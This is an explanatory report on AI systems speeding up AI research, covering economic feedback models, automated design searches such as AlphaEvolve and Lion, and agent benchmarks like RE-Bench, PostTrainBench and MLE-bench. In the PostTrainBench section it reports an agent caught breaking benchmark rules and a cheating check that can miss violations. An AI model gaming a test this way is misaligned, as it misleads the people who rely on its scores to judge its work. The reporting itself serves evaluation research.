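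They have almost no direct evidence on the third factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To reach the threshold, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would double research effort. This is the same break-even point as in the fully automated model.

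To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the first version of Anthropic's coding agent. The two are 16 ECI points apart. Studies at the beginning of that period had not established that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gives:

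ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

So research effort rose by at most about 9% per point, less than the 15% required. Effort would have had to rise by a factor of *e*^(16/6.5), or about 11.7, rather than 4, to reach the threshold over the whole period. The comparison is inexact because the engineers were reporting on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The fourfold figure is also too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reports are very likely overestimates, and even an accurate figure for personal uplift would overstate the gain in research effort, because an engineer who works four times as fast does not have four times as many chips for experiments. They cite one estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling the work people get done multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or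 about 1.6. The gain per ECI point then falls from 9% to about 3%, which is roughly a fifth of what the loop needs to speed up by itself and close to the more optimistic end of Naam's estimate.

The loop may also be stronger than this, because averaging over 16 points hides any recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, research effort would have risen by about 15% per point over those nine, which is right at the threshold.

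The threshold is also uncertain. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, which is below the unadjusted 9%. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The first part of that conclusion is reasonable, but more because the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated than because 9% is below 15%.

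### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

All these calculations hold the supply of chips constant, but better AI also brings in money that companies can spend on more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek developed a general model of such connections in a 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues adapt it. They add up three kinds of feedback:

- Better models help researchers find better algorithms.
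- Better models increase income, which pays for more training compute and data.
- Better models increase income, which pays for more chips to run experiments and automated researchers.

Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the three kinds of feedback add up to more than 1. Strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, would each be too low alone but would total 1.1. The second kind does not require AI to do any research. A company could sell access to a model, buy more chips with the proceeds and train a better model on them, even if people designed every algorithm.

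The strength of the financial feedback depends on whose income one counts. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. For the economy as a whole, they cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A single company may therefore benefit from this feedback long before it appears in national output.

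Feedback through hardware is slower than feedback through software. A company can start using a better algorithm within days, but new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software in the near term, but note that better hardware would make an intelligence explosion more likely. For the longer term, they cite a finding by Davidson and colleagues that growth can become explosive even while some tasks remain hard to automate, if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough.

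### More researchers or better ones

In the Jones equation, research labour is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other.

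If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more automated researchers, but they can do only the tasks they could already do. The tasks left to people then limit how fast research as a whole can go, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can take over more tasks, but the company gains no automated researchers and has to spread the same computing power over all of those tasks.

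In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the work, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough. This makes more precise Cotra's argument that the loop can sustain itself before companies automate the last task. The remaining human work holds back progress less when extra output on one task can better make up for a shortage on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks and its extra output cannot make up for any shortage of human work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli prefers, the limit is more than 300-fold, though a company would need almost unlimited inference compute to approach it.

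He estimates how fast capability is improving using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. He then uses the times people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still requires people. This step is the least certain because it assumes that the work inside an AI company has the same mix of short and long tasks as the tests.

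For each kind of progress, Tadepalli then calculates a return that has to exceed 1. The return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, the figure in the table of estimates above. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and only the capability return did in another 37%.

Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress matters far more than the other inputs. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

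Existing measurements cannot narrow this down much. One of Tadepalli's sources finds that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Another counts only improvements that help both small and large models, and finds a gain of about 9% a year. Tadepalli combines four such estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. He leaves out the computing power that experiments require, so his results may be too favourable to acceleration.

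### The time each round takes

In the basic model, software becomes infinitely efficient in finite time if *r* stays above 1 forever. In the illustrative case where each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. The model can still be used for the early part of the process, but this result is a sign that it is missing something.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the equations leave out the time each round of improvement takes. They treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. But a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can contribute to further research. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*.

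He proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up to infinity. Ray Solomonoff gave an example of such shrinking times in 1985. If the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, halving each time, all of them together take four years. But if every generation must last at least some minimum time, even a day, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability can't reach infinity in finite time.

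Progress can still speed up enormously. Suppose every round takes six months, but the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it and the third increases it eightfold. After 18 months, the software is 64 times as efficient and the growth rate is still rising. Ord's result therefore makes the more extreme mathematical version of an intelligence explosion much less likely, but does not rule out the version Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress happen within months.

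The generation time also makes the forecast tenfold acceleration harder to achieve. In that calculation the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, a company that trained a new model every three months would have to fit about six doublings into each round, making each model about 64 times as efficient as the one before. It might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by improving the tools around it. These rounds are much shorter, but nobody knows how much progress they could produce without a new pretraining run.

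Ord adds that most recent models describe an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. They show how a company might get more and more research labour from the same chips, but not how AI might become much more intelligent. He thinks this makes them something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the equations, which contain no measure of intelligence.

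### Beyond the historical data

These models are much more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for predicting what will happen. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve far higher rates. A formula that fits a research staff growing from hundreds to thousands may fail when the staff grows from thousands to millions within months.

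Faster progress in algorithms might make AI better at only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore improve rapidly at writing efficient training code, and perhaps at mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while improving much more slowly in fields where data is scarce. All the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration could hold inside one company without a comparable acceleration outside it.

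Better data would settle some of this. AI companies could publish what they spend on staff, on experiments and on running models for their own research. They could also measure the effect of extra labour directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

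## Designs and training data produced by learning systems

Economic models treat improvement in AI software as a single quantity, whether people or AI systems produce it. Since 2016, researchers have published individual cases in which a learning system designed part of later learning systems. These parts include network architectures, a training rule, chip layouts and some of the code that trains Google's Gemini models.

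### Propose, test, repeat

Nearly all of these cases use the same procedure. A generator proposes candidate designs, an evaluator automatically tests and scores each one, and the scores guide the next proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares one such loop to natural selection, with the generator supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness.

The generator can be useful even when most of its proposals fail, as long as testing them is quick. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, the search finds one about every 17 minutes when each test takes a second, but only about every three years when each test takes a day on the same machine.

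The score also has to be precise. If a design's score varies by 1% in either direction between runs, a search through thousands of designs will tend to pick lucky ones. The score must also measure what the engineers want, because a search will pick designs that score well even if they don't meet that goal. The running time of a routine is close to an ideal score. The value of a new architecture in a full-sized model is a much worse one, because researchers have to estimate it from small models.

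### Architecture search and random search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to design others. Their controller, a small network, chose a design one item at a time, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer. The system then built that design and trained it on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its accuracy on 5,000 other images determined a reward *R*, which changed the controller as follows:

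change in controller ∝ (*R* − *b*) × gradient of log *P*(choices)

Here *P* is the probability that the controller gave to the choices it made, and *b* is a moving average of earlier results. The controller became more likely to repeat its choices when the resulting design beat the average, and less likely when the design fell below it.

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), puts the duration at three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 chip-days. The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best human design of a similar kind. Another human design misclassified 3.46%, using a technique that Zoph and Le had left out of their search.

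The 3.65% error rate also depended on a change people made after the search. The search produced a network with an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error rate to 3.65%.

The simplest baseline for any search is to pick designs at random. Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search on a small language task, and the controller did better. But Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that the field had not tested random search fairly, for example because it fully trained every random candidate. They trained many random designs briefly and continued only with the promising ones. On CIFAR-10 this reached an error of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On a language benchmark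 the two were almost level, at 56.4 and 56.3. Another method, DARTS, still beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

A learned generator added little or nothing in the ENAS comparison. A likely reason is that people had already done much of the design work when they chose the search space. Researchers usually searched over small blocks assembled from components they knew were useful, then repeated the best block to make a full network. If most designs in such a space are decent, picking one at random works well.

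### The Lion optimiser

Random search fails badly when people have not narrowed the options in this way. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimiser, the rule that decides how much to change each parameter at each training step. An optimiser starts from the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering a parameter would reduce the model's errors. AdamW, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared, and uses both to set the step size.

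Each candidate was a short program built from 45 mathematical functions. The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each round it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. It then removed the oldest program. The system scored a program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one Google TPU v2 chip. The search took about 3,000 chip-days in total.

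The result, Lion, is simpler than AdamW. If *g* is the gradient and *m* is a running average of past gradients, its core is:

step = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Lion uses only the sign of each parameter's update, +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the same amount and only the direction varies. It stores one running average per parameter instead of two, which saves memory.

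Chen and colleagues found that the evolutionary search beat two baselines that were each given four times as much compute. One baseline tuned the constants in AdamW, and the other tried random programs. In a separate test, the best of more than two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW.

However, programs that scored well on small models often did not do well on larger ones. Lion was meant for jobs that could be more than 10,000 times as large as the test tasks. In half of 50 search runs, performance on a larger validation task began to fall early while the search score kept rising. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and simplified the winner.

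The Lion optimizer cut the compute for pretraining an image model by up to five times, and for language modelling by up to two times. However, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage over AdamW on some large language and image-text datasets. Google used Lion to train its production model for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

### The dispute over chip layout

Learning systems can help design the chips that later systems run on. One stage of chip design is macro placement, in which engineers decide where to put large components such as blocks of memory. Azalia Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a program trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, could within hours produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. Google later named the program AlphaChip.

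*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but notes that it needs a great many attempts to learn. The program places components one by one and gets its reward only at the end, so it receives little information about which placements were good. The reward is also a weak measure of a layout's quality, which depends on wire length, whether the wires fit, power delivery and electrical behaviour. Engineers can measure much of this only after further stages of design, so the program has to learn from a quick estimate.

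Outside researchers disputed that AlphaChip did better than older methods. The usual baseline is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Google's researchers replied that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the program first practises on other chips, and had used too little computing power.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), in a later revision, tests three versions of the system: one trained from scratch, one that starts from the pre-trained model Google released in August 2024, and one that starts from a model the testers pre-trained themselves. Including the two pre-trained versions addresses the objection about pre-training. But the tests cannot show how the system performed on Google's own chips, whose designs are secret, so the 2021 result is weak evidence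 that learning beat the alternatives.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The search that found Lion changed programs at random, so most of its changes were useless. A language model has read a great deal of code and can propose changes that a programmer might plausibly try. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system for doing this on a large scale. It runs in a loop:

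1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system takes a parent program and a few other good programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, with their scores and any background material from the engineer.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving an exact passage of code and its replacement.
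4. The system applies the edits and runs the scoring function. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail before they use much computing power.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones. The system could use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to test a single candidate.

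The database has to keep more than the current best program, or the search would soon stop producing new ideas. It combines an older method that keeps the best program of each of many different types with another that lets populations of programs develop separately for a while.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, could change one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a model. AlphaEvolve works on files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts of the system removed. On a matrix multiplication problem, the results got worse when the model was always given the original program instead of later versions, when the prompt contained no background, and when only a small model made suggestions. The loss from using a weaker model suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at improving the next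 Gemini.

### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

One result was a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processing power to spare, and the spare power then goes to waste. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule scores each machine as:

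score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The scheduler gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to its other aims. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use both resources in equal proportion. If the job would take half of each resource, the machine scores −3. If it would take half the processing power and a tenth of the memory, the machine scores −5.8, because it would be left with memory that later jobs might not be able to use.

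The rule did better than the existing one in a simulation on recent data not used in the search. Google then introduced it everywhere and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. This is strong evidence, because the new rule was compared with the one Google was already using and the gain held up in operation.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Chips handle large matrices in pieces called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected from real use. The other half were kept for testing the rule. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, and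 Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains why the second figure is so much smaller. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, which is a saving of about 19%. If that saving came to 1% of total training time, the kernel must originally have taken:

0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 5% of training time

Even a kernel that took no time to run would have shortened training by only about 5%. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the field makes a 1% gain roughly every three days. One such kernel would hardly affect the pace of AI progress, but a company could apply the same method to many other components.

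The saving in engineers' time may be more important than the 1%. Novikov and colleagues say this kind of tuning used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks. Either way, engineers can improve kernels they would previously have left alone.

The system also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for another central operation in language models, by 32% in one configuration that Google uses to run a model on graphics chips. Human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. The white paper does not report the total savings.

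The faster training came from a Gemini kernel that performs the same mathematical operation as before but divides it up differently. This speedup is separate from AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, though some accounts connect the two.

AlphaEvolve's feedback loop works, but it is weak and slow. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of feedback into the next AlphaEvolve takes months.

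### Later versions and simpler rivals

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, reports that engineers now regularly use the system in designing the next generation of TPUs. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of data that a computer keeps close at hand), where earlier efforts had taken people months. Google announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 and made the system generally available in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, later updated).

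Some outside customers report much larger gains than Google's own. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality. One plausible explanation is that Klarna's code had more room for improvement. AlphaEvolve had to beat a rule that experts had designed for the Gemini kernel, but the update does not say how well tuned Klarna's code was. These reports also come from the vendor and do not explain how the customers measured the gains.

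Other groups have built similar systems with fewer resources. The open-source program in *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses no program database. Its single script prompts a language model once per round to improve the best program so far. For $28, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways to pack circles.

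Like the earlier finding about random search, the circle-packing result suggests that much of the machinery may be unnecessary when a problem has an exact score that takes little compute. The result is consistent with the tests in which AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, because the script still builds on its best program, whereas in those tests the model started from the original program each time. It does not show that a simple script could handle kernels on Google's chips, where testing is slower and experts had written the rule to beat.

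AlphaEvolve's models propose edits but do not learn from the search. Their parameters stay fixed, so the next search starts with the same models. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adjusts a model's parameters to a problem while working on it. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more lasting form of learning, in which developers would train the next generation of models on what the search produced. AlphaEvolve would then produce training data as well as designs.

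### Training data from models

Models already filter web pages, label examples, write practice tasks and grade answers. Some of this work relies on a model's judgement, which can be useful even when it is often wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 web pages are worth training on, and a model keeps 90% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones. It keeps 18 good pages and 8 bad ones, which raises the share of good pages from 20% to 69%.

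However, the remaining mistakes may follow a pattern. If the filtering model rates confident writing as more accurate than it is, the filtered collection will contain too much confident writing, and the next model will learn from that collection. The same applies to models that label examples or grade essays.

Automatic checks avoid this problem where they exist. Chan and colleagues write that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Developers need problems whose answers a program can check, but they don't need people to write out the solutions.

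A common way to train a model on its own attempts works much like the training of Zoph and Le's controller. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. If two out of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need harder problems as models improve.

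Developers can also keep a model's correct solutions and use them as ordinary training examples for the same model or another one. These examples are better than the model's typical output. For instance, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce about five correct solutions in 100 attempts, and a model trained on those five can learn to solve the problem reliably.

The check usually covers less than the skill developers want to teach. A solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Chan and colleagues point out that fields such as biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, less reliable or more expensive. AI research itself is well suited to this kind of learning, since an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster.

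The effect of machine-generated training data on the pace of progress is harder to estimate than the effect of a kernel. Google DeepMind lists synthetic data generation among the areas AlphaEvolve has advanced, but gives no figure. A change in training data affects many abilities at once, and measuring its effect properly requires training one model with the new data and another without it.

### Failed searches and human help

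Companies have little reason to publish searches that found nothing. Novikov and colleagues do give a rough success rate for AlphaEvolve in mathematics. On more than 50 problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time, which leaves about 5% where it fell short. For engineering, they describe four applications that worked but don't say how many others Google tried, so the success rate there is unknown.

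Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers from major conferences that introduced new architecture search methods, and found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of them from what the researchers had released. Nearly all the papers reported only the best network found, presumably from a single run, so readers could not tell whether the result came from a good method or from luck.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attempt to improve safety tools for Gemini by using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve greatly improved on the starting program during the search, but the gains on the final test were smaller than the search scores had suggested. Its designs also became complicated late in the run. Building a good environment for the search and repeatedly correcting it took a lot of work.

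The work people do to set up an automated search is easy to miss in a report of the final result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve in mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system gave valid solutions. A company that counts only the days of automated search will overstate how much labour it saved. But much of the preparation may be reusable. For example, once engineers have a reliable way to score kernels, they can use it for the next chip.

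Even a complete record of the searches would not show what people would have found without them, but the answer is known in one case. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and Google's designers accepted the change. Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in Google's design process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

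In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon, an optimiser designed by people, which offers a partial comparison with Lion. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), replacing AdamW with Muon lowered the loss from 2.943 to 2.895. AdamW needed eight times as much training text to get from 2.943 to 2.801, so changing the optimiser achieved about a third of that gain with no extra text. Researchers were still finding large improvements by hand a year after Lion, in the same small piece of code that the automated search had explored.

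## Tests of AI agents on machine learning tasks

AlphaEvolve works on programs that engineers have prepared, with the scoring already in place. An AI agent can do more of the work, including deciding what to try and running the experiments. Researchers measure how well agents do this with small, self-contained AI research tasks, and in the best tests human experts attempt the same tasks.

### How to build such a test

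Test designers choose a task, such as making a training program run faster, and usually supply a working but unremarkable program as a starting point. They write a scoring function and set a budget in hours, chips or dollars. Then they recruit experts to attempt the task under the same conditions, to provide a human baseline.

Results on different tasks come in different units, so test designers often convert them to a common scale where the starting program scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. Suppose the starting program takes 100 minutes to train a model and the expert solution takes 40. On a linear scale, an agent that reduces the time to 70 minutes scores 0.5. If the test only checked whether agents reached 40 minutes, this agent would get the same result as one that made no improvement.

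Benchmarks of AI research often lack a human baseline because experts' time is expensive. METR (2026) notes that most report no baseline, or only a single score after 8 or 40 hours. A single score can mislead, because whether humans or AI agents do better can depend on how much time they are given.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, became a model for later tests. It consists of seven research engineering tasks. In one task, participants speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. In another, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger one. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the designers' strong solution, so the tasks were hard but feasible.

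With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With a total of 32 hours split across several attempts, and only the best attempt counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents probably led early because they can write and test a solution within minutes, while a person needs an hour or two just to understand the code. People then kept finding improvements, whereas the agents of 2024 soon ran out of useful ideas.

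METR later included RE-Bench tasks in the test suite it uses to measure time horizon. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Because the suite also includes other software tasks, a 12-hour time horizon does not establish that agents now outperform experts who have eight hours for research engineering. In July 2026 METR still described agents as ahead of people at small budgets and behind them at large ones.

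### A training program made 52 times faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, and calls Claude superhuman at this part of research.

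Comparing Claude's 52-fold speedup with the 4-fold speedup of human researchers may overstate Claude's lead. A 4-fold speedup is two doublings, and a 52-fold speedup is about 5.7. If each later doubling took a researcher two to four hours, as the first two did, reaching 52-fold would take 11 to 23 hours in total. Later doublings are usually harder, so it would probably take longer, and some researchers might never reach 52-fold. But the human result covers only one working day, so the test cannot show how Claude would compare with a researcher who had a month.

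The result also depends on how slow the original code was. Anthropic warns against treating the multiple as a real-world training speedup, and considers the comparison between models more informative because they all started from the same code. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% gain on a Gemini kernel that Google's experts had already tuned.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training. An agent gets a small pretrained model, one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. It gets no starting code or training data, so it has to find or make both. The test pairs each of four models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice. A language model checks every run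 for cheating, and flagged runs get the original model's score.

The comparison is with the official versions of the same four models, post-trained by the companies that made them. The average weights each benchmark by 1 divided by the gap between the untrained and official models' scores, so closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from researchers at several Chinese institutions including Alibaba, reports newer results under the same rules.

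| Model or agent | Weighted average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Untrained models with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| The TrainExplorer system, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
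| Official models | 51.1 | 100% |

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt raises the untrained models' score to 18.1. These models often give a correct answer in the wrong format, so an agent can gain many points just by teaching them to follow instructions. For that reason, Rank and colleagues expected scores to reach about 30 fairly easily and then rise more slowly. The best agents passed 30 within eight months. It is not yet clear whether the remaining gap will be harder to close.

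The averages combine very different results for different skills. Models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol score 94% at function calling (writing a correctly formed command for another program), against 85% for the official models. They score lower than the official models in competition mathematics, at 7.5% against 29%, and in creative writing, at 26% against 70%. Unlike good writing, function calling has an exact format that a model can learn from examples in a few hours.

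Even the wins over official models need careful interpretation. In the March results, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% at function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. Google had used far more computing power, but it was making a general-purpose model, while the agent only had to raise one score. The checks had also caught the same agent breaking the rules on this benchmark with three of the four models. The 89% run must have passed the check to keep its score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss violations.

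Agents also used few methods. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Agents spent most of their time revising the data and settings for the method they had started with, and many stopped long before the ten hours were up.

The TrainExplorer system is designed to correct these habits. One agent first chooses possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Others then run experiments that change only one component at a time, which isolates the effect of each change. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, the system raised the score from 31.7 to 39.0. In a separate test on one of the four pretrained models, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning step and to 34.2 without the rule about single changes. These results suggest that some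 of the agents' weakness comes from poor experimental practice, which people can partly fix by organising the work better.

Running Claude Opus 4.6 on all 28 combinations cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 in chip rental, or at most about $57 per trained model. At that price, even a disappointing agent can be worth using if someone can quickly tell whether the model it trained is good.

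### Data-science competitions

The standard test for data analysis is *MLE-bench*, which OpenAI built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The original leaderboards provide the human baseline, and an agent's score is usually the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal. Agents normally get 24 hours for each competition. *MLEvolve* (2026) estimates that an experienced engineer would need less than two hours for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

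In late 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, reached medal level in 16.9% of the competitions. By early 2026 the best result was over 60%, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). In August Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab claimed in *ScienceFlow* (2026) that its system reached 70.2% in the lab's own tests, almost five percentage points above the best earlier result the paper cites.

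Medals are a noisy way to compare agents. *MLE-World* (2026) explains that a gold medal in a competition with 1,000 teams requires finishing in the top 12, so a tiny change in accuracy can decide whether an agent gets one. In its tests, one agent won gold 11.8% of the time and another 5.9%, but the second submitted valid solutions far more often and finished about ten percentile points higher on average.

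A more serious problem is that Kaggle's winners publish their methods. An agent that can search the web may find the winning solution to the competition it is working on, and a library of advice drawn from Kaggle may also contain that solution. Excluding the competition by name is not enough, because entrants in a later contest in the same series may reuse the winner's code. Concern about this was one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard stopped taking new entries. *Praxist* (2026) adds that existing entries follow different procedures, so they are not directly comparable.

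Jin and colleagues built a successor that controls for this leak. They set aside 12 competitions as tests and drew advice only from 148 others that the 12 could not have influenced. The advice raised an agent's average score by 123.9%. On an energy-forecasting task, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related competitions involved energy.

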